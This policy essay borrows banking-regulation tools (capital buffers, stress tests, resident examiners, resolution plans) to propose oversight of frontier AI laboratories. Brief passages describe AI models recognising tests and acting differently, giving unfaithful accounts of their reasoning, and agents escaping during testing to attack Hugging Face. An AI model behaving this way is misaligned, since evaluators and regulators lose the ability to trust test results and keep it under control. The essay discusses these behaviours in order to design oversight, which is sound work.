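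The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. Mehta uses the upper end of each range instead, so that a laboratory pays for uncertainty about its model:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X falls into it. Fully disclosing which tools the agent can use would probably not change this on its own, although Mehta attributes the result to the laboratory's failure to do so. By his own figures, full disclosure that fixed autonomy at 0.70 would still leave a score of 5.25 × 10^25. If the laboratory instead fixed reach at 0.15 and left autonomy uncertain, the score would drop to 3.8 × 10^25, below the threshold.

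Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of them work for the laboratory.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The top tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X has had too little testing. Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in short exchanges but less so during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The laboratory would then have to accept four restrictions:

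- The agent may send data only to approved destinations on the network.
- It may not write to the code pipeline until an independent audit is complete.
- The laboratory may not give it more users or more tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before officials reconsider its tier.

Model X's laboratory can test the agent more or let it do less, a choice similar to the one a bank faces when it is short of capital. The second restriction already limits what the agent can do, because it stops the agent from writing to the pipeline.

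The post *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more literal translation, in which AI laboratories would hold financial capital in proportion to the misalignment risk of their models. This would give laboratories a direct financial reason to build safer models, and the money could in principle compensate victims. But someone would still have to measure misalignment, and money cannot reverse the release of a pathogen. The post also suggests charging the companies that use AI, so that laboratories would compete on alignment as well as on intelligence and price. That might work for a chatbot that many companies buy, but it would not work for Model X, which has no outside customers.

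### Gaming the metrics

A laboratory could satisfy these metrics without making its models much safer. Model X's laboratory could meet the 1,000-hour minimum without outside testers if its own staff spent about 3,300 hours testing, which 21 people could do in a month. They could spend much of that time repeating attacks that had already failed. Mehta wants to discount repeated work, but his formula does not yet do so.

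The access weights have a better effect, because they give a developer that wants credit for outside testing a reason to let the testers see more. The national institute's 80 hours count as only 32 because the laboratory let it do little more than send queries. If the laboratory gave the institute access to the model's internals, all 80 hours would count.

Banks have gamed risk weights by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models. Mehta cites the Basel Committee's main answer, the output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain this way. A bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 percent of the figure that the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With an 8 percent capital requirement, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion. The Committee also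 rewrote the market risk rules from scratch after banks had gamed the old ones.

For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables that any trained evaluator could use to assign autonomy and reach. Laboratories would have to publish the score from the tables next to their own, and outside auditors could check both and penalise serious misreporting. He does not suggest a percentage for a floor, but Basel's 72.5 percent can illustrate the effect. If Model X's laboratory claimed an autonomy of 0.4 and a reach of 0.05, the model's ECAR would be 6 × 10^24. If the standard tables gave Mehta's central estimates, the floor would raise the score to 2.3 × 10^25, almost four times as much.

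A floor is only as reliable as the standard method used to calculate it. Regulators can check the standard weight for mortgages against decades of defaults, but they have no such record for an autonomy score of 0.70, and two careful evaluators using the same table could both be wrong. The floor would still be useful because it would stop a laboratory from rating its own work too generously, but it would not show that the rating was correct.

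### A surge index

Mehta's counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap is the Capability Surge Index. Its main input is how fast the combined ECAR of the most important laboratories has recently grown. He adds two faster signals: whether models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds announced in advance, and how fast scores are rising on standard tests for AI agents. Officials would consider tightening requirements for all these laboratories when the index rose and loosening them when it fell. They could depart from the index, much as central banks can depart from the credit gap, but would have to explain each decision publicly. Mehta does not say how to combine the three inputs or what reading should prompt action, so the index has no equivalent of Basel's thresholds of 2 and 10 points.

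The main input is flawed because it measures autonomy relative to the current leader. Suppose five laboratories have equal computing power and reach, and their models are equally autonomous, so all score 1. If one laboratory then builds a model that is twice as autonomous, the new model scores 1 and the other four drop to 0.5. Combined ECAR falls by 40 percent, from 5 units to 3, even though the industry has become more capable. Mehta regards this re-anchoring as a strength, and it may well be one for comparing laboratories. Spotting a surge, however, would require a fixed scale, for example one set at the level of the leading model in a chosen year.

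A larger problem is that AI may not have a cycle at all. When a credit boom ends, borrowers repay or default, and the excess debt shrinks. AI capability may grow faster or slower, but it doesn't usually shrink, because developers still know how to build what they have built. If capability doubles in one year and then stays level for a year, its growth rate falls from 100 percent to zero. Regulators following the index would then loosen the rules, even though models would still be twice as capable as before the surge.

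Mehta accepts that capability may only rise in the long run. He uses "cyclical" to describe the speed of progress, which has varied from one generation of models to the next. Only the surge-related part of the requirements would relax, so his design is less careless than it first looks. The part that depends on each model's own ECAR would remain. Relaxing the surge-related part makes sense if it is meant to deal with haste, because laboratories that release models in quick succession have less time to test each one, and they get some of that time back when the pace slows. Relaxing it makes less sense if the worry is what the models can do, since a pause in progress does not make an existing model less dangerous.

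Releasing the buffer in a crisis worked best in Spain, but it has no obvious equivalent for AI. Central banks relax capital rules in a slump so that banks will lend more, whereas a regulator would not reduce testing requirements because an AI system had escaped its developer's control. The closest parallel might be to require laboratories to keep spare computing power and safety staff in quiet periods, so that officials could direct them to an emergency. This would resemble the positive neutral buffer and would not depend on anyone recognising a surge.

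Timing is also a problem. Banks get up to a year's notice of a higher buffer, and if capability doubled every six months, models could be four times as capable by the time a similar requirement took effect. Mehta would shorten the measurement period to between a few weeks and a few quarters, and would let officials tighten controls immediately when a model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. But laboratories that expected stricter rules after a milestone might hurry to reach it first, or hide that they had reached it. He hopes to prevent this by making increases gradual and predictable. Predictable increases are hard to reconcile with the moving thresholds he also wants, which work only if laboratories cannot easily anticipate them.

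Mehta thinks that rules that can loosen are also more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. Finance offers limited support for this. Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *Macroprudential Regulation, Complexity, and Systemic Risk*, observe that the post-crisis rulebook is stricter and more complex than the one it replaced, and that major economies are now reopening it. The rulebook includes a buffer designed to loosen, but this has not protected the rest from revision.

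### The argument over pace

In 2026 the idea of slowing the whole industry moved from policy papers into public debate. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but neither company can achieve the other two steps alone.

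Amodei's case for coordination resembles the case for a countercyclical buffer, because a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, as a cautious bank does in a boom. Unlike Amodei, Mehta would tie the amount of restraint to a published index and require officials to justify each decision.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had held back one of its own models (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). This microprudential answer may be enough for a fault that a company can find in its own model, but it does not address the pressure that companies put on one another. President Trump rejected restraint more broadly, promising never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

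Opponents of a slowdown can make a stronger argument from the British lending data. If lending by foreign branches offset a third of the restraint on banks within one well-regulated country, a slowdown in one country could shift much of the work to developers elsewhere. The leakage might be even larger for AI, since a customer can often switch models faster than a company can arrange a new loan. This is a strong argument against a purely national slowdown, but a much weaker one against a slowdown that covered all the leading developers.

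Anthropic's record shows how hard it is for one company to hold back. Its earlier safety policies committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Mehta notes that version 3.0, effective February 2026, replaced those commitments with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

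If every laboratory adopted that condition, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. A laboratory that was far ahead might pause, but it would also be under the least pressure to cut corners. Restraint would be weakest when competition was fiercest, the same procyclical pattern that the countercyclical buffer exists to correct. Anthropic's change still has a reasonable defence, which is that if the more careful developers stop and the less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones will build the most advanced models. A company that believes this can drop its own pledge and still sincerely want a rule that binds everybody.

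An agreement among the companies would be a poor substitute for such a rule. Each company would be tempted to break it once it suspected a rival had, and the leading laboratories could use it to protect their position. Central banks avoid both problems because the law lets them impose a buffer on every bank they supervise, including those that object. No American official has that power over AI developers, and given his promise, Trump is unlikely to support creating it.

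## Stress tests and inspection from inside

Capital requirements depend on what a bank owns today. A stress test estimates how much capital the bank would have left after a severe recession, which may be too little even if the bank meets every current rule. Early in 2009, American supervisors tested the country's 19 largest bank holding companies and found that ten needed more capital, although all 19 had exceeded the minimum capital standards at the end of 2008, many by a wide margin.

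### The 2009 test, step by step

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) explains the method, which had five steps:

1. Supervisors gave every bank the same two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. One followed the consensus forecast, and the other was a deeper and longer recession.
2. Each bank estimated its losses. Supervisors supplied typical loss rates, such as 18 to 20 percent on credit cards in the harsher scenario, then checked and adjusted the banks' figures. The five banks with the largest trading businesses also had to apply a market shock like that of late 2008.
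3. Supervisors worked out how much capital each bank would have at the end of 2010 in the harsher scenario. To pass, a bank needed common equity of at least 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and at least 6 percent when preferred shares and similar capital also counted.
4. They published the results for each bank, although they normally keep examination findings confidential.
5. A bank that fell short had 30 days to design a plan and until early November to raise the capital.

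A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, common equity of $6 billion and preferred shares of $4 billion. In the harsher scenario it loses $9 billion and has $5 billion of earnings and reserves to absorb the loss. Tax relief at 35 percent, the rate the supervisors assumed, reduces the remaining $4 billion loss to $2.6 billion. Ignoring dividends and limits on the tax relief, the bank ends with enough total capital, at 7.4 percent of risk-weighted assets, but its common equity is too low at 3.4 percent, so it has to raise $600 million. Most of the ten banks' actual shortfall was also in common equity, because they relied too heavily on other kinds of capital.

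In the harsher scenario, the 19 banks lost $599 billion. They lost 9.1 percent of their loans over two years, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Measured from the end of 2008, the ten weak banks were $185 billion short of capital. By the time the results came out, the shortfall had fallen to $75 billion, the figure people remember, because the banks had sold assets, restructured their capital and earned more than the scenario assumed. Citigroup accounted for most of the drop. Its shortfall shrank from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because it had offered to exchange preferred shares for common ones.

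Nine of the ten raised the money privately, according to the GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got it from the Treasury. The GAO also compared actual losses in 2009 with half of the two-year loss rates in the harsher scenario. The banks lost 1.9 percent on first mortgages, well below the resulting range of 3.5 to 4.25 percent, but 10.1 percent on credit cards, slightly above the range for cards. Supervisors had designed the scenario to be worse than they expected, so the lower mortgage losses do not make it wrong. GMAC's results are more troubling, because in several categories it lost more in one year than supervisors had projected for two.

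### Did the test calm the markets?

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, called the bank stress test one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave anxious investors credible information about the losses to come (*Stress Testing Banks*, 2013).

*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) describes a study that checked this by looking for unusual share price movements around each announcement. Investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, since those banks' shares had fallen behind the others before the government announced the test, but they had not worked out how large the gaps were. Shares in the ten weak banks rose when the results came out, which suggests that investors had feared worse. After allowing for what investors expected, the researchers found that shares in banks with larger gaps did worse. *The Information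 Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), the published version of the study, reports the same finding.

*Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Neretina, Sahin and de Haan, 2014), however, found that the 2009 results had no effect on bank share prices. It did find, as Morgan and his co-authors had, that insuring against a bank's default became cheaper. The evidence that the test reassured creditors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affected share prices. Later tests seem to inform investors too. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors treat the annual results as a signal of banks' resilience, not just of future dividends.

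The effect of the test is hard to separate from that of the government money behind it. In February 2009 the Treasury offered capital to any tested bank that could not raise its own, and Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the results to justify nationalising banks. Morgan found that shares in the weak banks also rose after those statements, more than two months before the results were released. Some observers told the GAO that publishing a bank's weaknesses without such a guarantee could start a run on it.

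An AI regulator could not offer such a guarantee. Public money can cover a bank's capital shortfall within days, but a laboratory whose model fails a safety test needs a better model or better safeguards, which take research. Publishing the results is also riskier, because if a regulator announces that a certain model is unusually good at breaking into banks' software, criminals learn which model to use.

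### Testing the whole system at once

Because supervisors tested all 19 banks against the same hypothetical recession, they could add up the results and see how the largest banks would fare together. Bernanke calls this the macroprudential side of stress testing. But the supervisors fixed the course of the recession in advance, so one bank's reaction could not worsen another's losses in the test.

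The five banks in the earlier fire-sale example show how such a test can miss the losses caused by banks selling at the same time. Suppose a supervisor tests them against a 1 percent fall in the price of their bonds, with a pass mark of 4 percent. Each bank loses $1 of its $5 of capital, ends with a ratio just above 4 percent and passes. When the supervisor asks what they would do next, each bank plans to sell 19 bonds to get back to 5 percent, which would work if nobody else were selling. The supervisor estimates that sales of 95 bonds would push the price down to $0.97, and runs a second round at that price. Each bank now has $2 of capital and a ratio of about 2.5 percent, so all five fail.

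Danielsson's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* describes the Bank of England's 2024 "system-wide exploratory scenario" as an early experiment in interactive stress testing, in which firms could adjust their strategies as conditions changed during the simulation.

The second round is reliable only if banks accurately predict how they would react. Danielsson argues that in a crisis banks stop maximising profit and try to survive, and that the first to act decisively is the most likely to survive. A manager who fills in a questionnaire in calm conditions may sincerely expect to be patient, then sell quickly when a crisis comes.

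In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating critical AI and cloud providers and running AI-specific stress tests of the British financial sector. The designations made since then let regulators demand information that such tests would need, but they do not yet cover any specialist AI developer.

A test of this kind would have to cover the whole system to be much use. Suppose ten banks use the same AI model to screen payments for fraud, and all have named the same backup supplier, which can take on only four new customers a week. If regulators test the banks separately, all ten pass, because each has a sensible plan. But if the model's supplier fails and they all switch at once, six banks will still have no screening after a week.

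Danielsson would go further and connect the authorities' AI systems directly to those of the banks, so that officials could test how the banks' systems respond to hypothetical shocks. This might allow hundreds of rounds, compared with a few in a human exercise. He also expects AI to shorten crises from days to minutes or hours, which strengthens the case for a direct link. The case for testing these systems together is stronger if, as Meng and Chen tentatively find, investors who use AI keep erring together in a crisis while other investors' results diverge. But the banks would have to trust the regulator with their trading systems, and the results would be worthless if those systems responded differently to a test than to a real shock.

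### How tests of AI models compare

Developers and government institutes already test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for how well they resist misuse. The table compares the usual arrangement for these tests with the 2009 bank stress test.

| | Bank stress test, 2009 | Tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One recession for all 19 banks | Tasks that each developer or outside tester chooses, such as carrying out a cyberattack |
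| Pass mark | Set by supervisors, the same for every bank | Mostly set by the developer in its own safety policy |
| Who does the testing | Banks first, then supervisors | Developers, contractors and some government institutes |
| Publication | Supervisors published each bank's results | Developers mostly choose what to publish |
| Consequence | Raise capital within about six months | Mostly the developer's decision |

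The EU's AI Act is the main exception, because it legally requires developers to test models with systemic risk. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs tests, but Mehta notes that since 2025 it has concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. This leaves much of the work on loss of control to the developers.

The pass mark and the consequence are the weakest parts, because a developer can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did when it replaced its earlier commitments to pause. A bank in 2009 could not lower the 4 percent threshold or give itself another year. Mehta's buffers would fix part of this, since Model X's laboratory faces thresholds and restrictions it did not choose.

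It matters less that developers do much of the testing themselves. American supervisors also started from the banks' own estimates in 2009, because they had no time for anything else. By 2013, according to Bernanke, the Federal Reserve had more than 40 models of its own and data on over 350 million retail loans, and was close to producing fully independent estimates. AI regulators could also start with developers' tests and then build their own, but they would need a comparable right to inspect the laboratories.

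An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bank supervisors never had this problem with loan books, because borrowers don't start repaying when a supervisor chooses a harsh scenario. Bank managers can try to influence a test, but they do it by changing their figures or holdings, which an examiner can check.

This makes a bad result on a safety test stronger evidence than a good one. If a model helps design a weapon during a test, the testers know it can, but if it refuses or fails, they know only that it did so under those conditions. A regulator should therefore be quicker to act on a bad result than to relax after a good one.

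Asking the model to explain itself is not much help. Reed and colleagues point out that an AI system can give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not reflect how it reached the decision. They also describe "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions, so even an accurate result may become outdated while the agent is in use.

Testing a model can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A bank stress test is a calculation and causes no defaults, but a test of an AI agent runs the agent itself, which may escape, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Any rule that requires more testing should also set security requirements for the tests.

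### Rehearsing the response

Stress tests measure whether a bank could absorb a loss. Mehta also wants to measure whether people would respond properly to an AI emergency. He would do this with the exercises mentioned earlier, in which a red team plays the attackers and a blue team plays the defenders. He names four measures but does not define them, so the explanations in this table are one reasonable reading.

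| Measure | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Time to triage | How long officials take to rank a report and send it to the right group |
| Mitigation uptake | How many of the affected developers apply the fix |
| Dwell time | How long an intruder or compromised system stays active |
| Disclosure quality | Whether the report gives defenders what they need |

It makes sense to use all four measures. If officials pass on a report within an hour but only two of five laboratories apply the fix, three are still exposed, and a measure of speed alone would not show that. Mehta would use the results to revise the emergency plans and the safety requirements. He also wants to compare teams that use his reporting system with teams that rely on current arrangements. That comparison would provide the first real evidence on whether the system helps.

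He sets no pass mark, and nothing happens to a laboratory that performs badly. That is reasonable for a pilot, because people who expect punishment will rehearse for the exercise and conceal their mistakes. But it makes the exercises more like a fire drill than like the 2009 test. The players also know it is a drill, so they may respond faster than they would to a report at three in the morning that could well be a false alarm.

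### Inspectors who stay

Supervisors run annual stress tests and also keep examiners on site at the largest banks. Examiners like these supplied some of the knowledge behind the 2009 stress test results. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on that test, according to Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to have evaluators embedded in their companies. These evaluators look like the AI version of resident examiners, and they could be especially valuable because models can recognise tests. Someone inside the company can study what an agent did during ordinary work, when it had no particular reason to think it was being tested. They can also read the logs rather than trust the agent's explanation, and talk to the engineers who are worried about the agent.

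How much evaluators achieve will depend on their access and independence. Under Mehta's formula for testing hours, 1,000 hours of work by a fully independent evaluator count as 1,000 if the evaluator can access the model's internals, but as only 200 if the evaluator has the same access as a customer. If the company also chooses and pays the evaluator, and officials therefore cut the independence weight to 0.7, the 200 hours fall to 140.

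A bank cannot send its examiner away, and no access arrangement can give an evaluator the same protection. An evaluator admitted under a company's pledge can stay only as long as the company keeps the pledge. Bank examiners can also report serious problems to an authority that can order the bank to fix them. Without such an authority, an evaluator who finds a serious problem can do little more than complain to management or resign.

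Inspectors who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions or hope to work there. To stop laboratories from capturing their regulators, Mehta proposes disclosure of private meetings and a waiting period before officials can take jobs at the laboratories. Embedded evaluators would need similar rules, probably stricter ones, because they would spend far more time with the company than most officials do.

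Evaluators who each saw only one laboratory would be a microprudential tool, however good they were. Bernanke explains that the Federal Reserve came to supplement its on-site examiners with specialist teams that compared several banks at once. If embedded evaluators' contracts forbid them to share findings, two of them could find the same flaw in shared software and each report it as a minor local problem. The pledges would be much more useful if the evaluators could report to a central body like Mehta's coordinator.

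### The same test, the same blind spots

Giving every firm the same test may make them all vulnerable to the same mistake. Bernanke worried that if the Federal Reserve published its models in full, banks would stop maintaining their own and adopt the official ones, because that would be the easiest way to pass. The result would be a "model monoculture" that a single error could bring down. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the tests already suppress diversity in risk management and expose the whole system to the weaknesses of the Federal Reserve's models. It wants Congress to ban regulators' risk models and set a simple, conservative capital standard instead.

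The argument has become more urgent since the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to disclose the equations, variables and coefficients behind its tests. American Banker reported that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, volatile results and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. These complaints are fair, because the results help to set how much capital large banks must hold. But Barr (2025), a member of the Federal Reserve's board, dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warning that banks would game the published models and that the test would provide "illusory comfort". In February 2026 the board proposed to freeze the capital buffers it derives from the tests instead of updating them with that year's results. Barr (2026) dissented again and said that the tests were already stagnating.

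Cato's remedy would not work for AI, because no simple ratio shows whether a model is safe. Without common tests, a regulator could not compare laboratories. Cato's objection still applies, however, because developers who train their models to pass one well-known test may all overlook whatever it leaves out.

Whether a common test is a bad idea depends on what a regulator fears most. Suppose five laboratories have models with the same dangerous fault, and any one test has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If all five use the same test, the chance that all of them miss the fault is 10 percent. If they use five unrelated tests, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one misses it rises from 10 percent to 41 percent.

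A bank supervisor would usually prefer the second arrangement, since the financial system can survive one bank failing much more easily than five. But the common test is safer against the danger Bremmer and Suleyman feared, which is that a single "breakout" model could do damage everywhere.

The best option is to run all five tests on every model, which lowers the chance of missing the fault anywhere to 1 in 100,000. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real tests overlap: the people who write them read the same papers and move between the same employers. Running every test would also cost more, and laboratories would have to share tests they now keep private. The Federal Reserve under Bernanke similarly required banks to run their own scenarios as well as the official one, and found the differences in results informative.

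Regulators could reduce gaming by publishing the dangers they test for and the pass marks, while keeping each set of test questions secret until they replace it. A developer that failed would need a way to appeal, perhaps to a second evaluator with access to the same questions. Otherwise the developer would have the same complaint that Bowman made on behalf of the banks.

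## Responding to a crisis

Tests and inspections make bank failures rarer, but some banks still fail. Financial authorities therefore prepare emergency lending, trading halts, plans for winding up a bank, and standing groups of officials from the countries where the bank operates, all of which need to be set up before a crisis. Two bank failures in March 2023 tested some of these preparations.

### What the instruments need

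Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so in a panic even a solvent bank may be unable to sell its assets fast enough to repay depositors. Banks therefore need a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends them cash and takes their assets as security. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot's classic advice was to lend freely, at a high interest rate, against good security. The central bank cannot run out of its own currency, but the failing bank must have security to offer, and someone must decide, often overnight, whether it is solvent.

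American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, reduce each firm's choice in a falling market to running or staying. A halt interrupts the rush to get out first. While it lasts, nobody gains by being a few seconds quicker, and buyers have time to work out what the shares are worth.

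A trading halt works only if it covers every place where the shares trade and traders know when the market will reopen. A publicly known trigger can also backfire, because investors may rush to sell before the market reaches it. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within the week, after the halts had closed the market early twice.

A resolution plan sets out how authorities would wind up or restructure a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. The largest banks must also issue bonds that authorities can cancel or turn into shares. For example, a bank with $100 billion of assets might have $80 billion of deposits, $12 billion of these bonds and $8 billion of shareholders' capital. If it loses $10 billion, the shareholders' capital is wiped out and the bank owes $2 billion more than it has. The authorities then cancel the bonds and give the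 bondholders all the shares. This leaves the bank with $90 billion of assets and $80 billion of deposits, so it has $10 billion of capital. The depositors lose nothing, and the bondholders have exchanged $12 billion of claims for shares worth about $10 billion.

The plan works only if the bank sold the bonds years earlier and foreign courts accept their cancellation. The rescued bank will probably need emergency loans too, because depositors may keep withdrawing money until they believe the rescue will work.

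For each global systemically important bank, the home regulator also runs a crisis management group with the authorities of the main host countries. The group reviews the resolution plan and agrees in advance who will tell whom what. Its members need legal permission to share confidential information, and the host authorities need some confidence that the home country won't protect its own creditors at their expense.

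### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Most of the deposits were above the insured limit, and many belonged to technology companies whose founders and investors were in constant contact.

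Danielsson and Uthemann trace the failure to the bank's accounts, which valued government bonds at their historical cost. When interest rates rose and the bonds lost market value, the loss did not reduce the bank's reported capital. By the end of 2022 the unreported loss was about $15 billion, and the bank's capital was about $16 billion. It is therefore debatable whether the bank was solvent but short of cash, the kind of bank Bagehot had in mind. It had also pledged too few securities to the Federal Reserve in advance and could not transfer more in time.

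Over the weekend the Federal Reserve opened a new programme that lent to other banks against government bonds at face value. A bond with a face value of $100 and a market price of $85 could secure a loan of $100. These terms were more generous than Bagehot's rule, and the programme calmed depositors elsewhere, but Silicon Valley Bank had failed two days earlier.

Basel III's liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* explains the 30 days as time for the G20 governments to coordinate their response, and argues that in a serious AI crisis the response time should be one day at most. The article gives no calculation for the one-day figure, but it is right that software can do damage before governments would usually meet.

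But a bank can have far less than 30 days, because that figure rests on assumptions about how fast customers withdraw their money. The standard assumes, for example, that over the month ordinary companies withdraw 40 percent of the uninsured deposits they don't need for daily operations. Silicon Valley Bank, which American rules had exempted from the ratio, was about to lose some 85 percent of its deposits in two days. Banking crises can already unfold within a day, and the authorities have not yet worked out how to respond that quickly.

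Unlike Silicon Valley Bank, Credit Suisse had a resolution plan, a large stock of loss-absorbing bonds, and a crisis management group in which Swiss, American and British authorities had spent several years preparing for its failure. On 15 March the Swiss authorities declared that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements, and the bank arranged to borrow up to 50 billion francs from the central bank, but customers kept leaving. On 19 March the government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs, with the help of emergency legislation and public guarantees.

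The resolution plan was ready that weekend, but the Swiss authorities chose the merger because they feared that putting a global bank through resolution in such nervous markets would spread the panic. They cancelled about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds, but the shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received 3 billion francs from UBS.

The plan may have strengthened the government's bargaining position with UBS by giving it an alternative. But if officials with years of preparation would rather improvise a merger than use their plan, markets will doubt that they will ever use one for a bank of that size. A merger also needs a healthy rival large enough to buy the failing firm, and Switzerland has now used its only one.

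### Switching off a model

The closest AI equivalent to a trading halt is cutting off access to a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests from one customer or all customers within minutes, which is faster than any tool bank regulators have.

In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon got round one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both models under export controls. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable them worldwide overnight. The company restored access about two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

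The switch worked, but it lacked almost everything else that makes a trading halt useful. Nobody had published a trigger for the suspension or knew what would end it. The order also covered only one company. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable rival models could do the same things. If Anthropic was right, anyone who wanted to misuse those capabilities could get them from a competitor, as if one exchange had suspended a share that all the others still traded.

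Withdrawing a model also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. The ten banks in the earlier example, which shared one fraud-screening model and one small backup supplier, would be in trouble whether the model failed or the government suspended it. An authority that can order a suspension therefore needs milder options, such as blocking one function or limiting access to customers whose identity the developer has checked. It also needs to know who depends on the model. Britain's regime for critical third parties is meant to provide that information.

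A month after the suspension, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models before release. If flaws were found later, developers would deal with them through a managed patching process instead of a sudden order. This would be more predictable, but TechCentral points out that Washington would keep its export-control powers and could still ignore the process. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that the June order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that falls out of favour. A trading halt does not calm a market if traders suspect it is political, and AI companies may be slower to report flaws if they expect a report to lead to a shutdown.

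### A living will for a laboratory

An AI developer could fail simply by running out of money. Its customers would want the model to keep working, and a resolution plan could arrange this at fairly low cost. The developer would deposit a copy of the model with a trustee, name a company that could run it, and set aside a few months of operating costs. American regulators did something similar when Silicon Valley Bank failed, using a temporary bank to give customers access to their money by the following Monday. Handing over a model would be easier in one respect, because a copy works as well as the original and nobody has to value a portfolio of loans over a weekend. But the trustee's copy would need strong security, because it could also be stolen.

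If the model itself is dangerous, the plan has to cover shutting it down. Officials would need a list of every place where it runs, the names of the people who can revoke its access to other systems, and a shutdown order that ensures users such as hospitals get a substitute first. Mehta's working groups of defenders would prepare some of these steps and pass the most severe cases to the US National Security Council.

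A bank's resolution plan can impose losses on bondholders while keeping the payment system running. A flawed AI model is harder to split this way, because the faulty part and the useful part are usually the same file. A plan to shut down a model is therefore harder to carry out than a bank's resolution plan, and Swiss officials hesitated to use even a bank's plan. Officials are more likely to use a shutdown plan if they have rehearsed it on a small scale, perhaps by switching off one model for one group of customers for an hour.

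### Why nobody can recall released weights

These measures depend on the developer controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend. Users can also ignore updates and retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

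Taking the file off hosting sites, as Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to do, only prevents new downloads. If 10,000 people have the file and 99 percent delete it on request, a hundred copies remain, and each owner can make more. Bank authorities don't face this problem because a deposit is an entry in a ledger that the bank controls, so they can freeze the money by freezing the ledger.

Releasing a model's weights prevents authorities from shutting it down even when a shutdown is justified, but there is still a serious argument for release. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, holds that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. Defenders get the model as well as attackers, and no government can arbitrarily switch it off overnight. After a release, however, authorities can only protect the likely targets, for example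 by repairing the software the model could attack or by asking cloud companies to refuse to run it.

### No central bank for AI failures

A central bank can stop a run because depositors all want money, and it can create as much as they ask for. Its promise to lend may be enough on its own, because depositors who believe it have less reason to withdraw. By contrast, confidence that someone will fix a software flaw does not remove the flaw.

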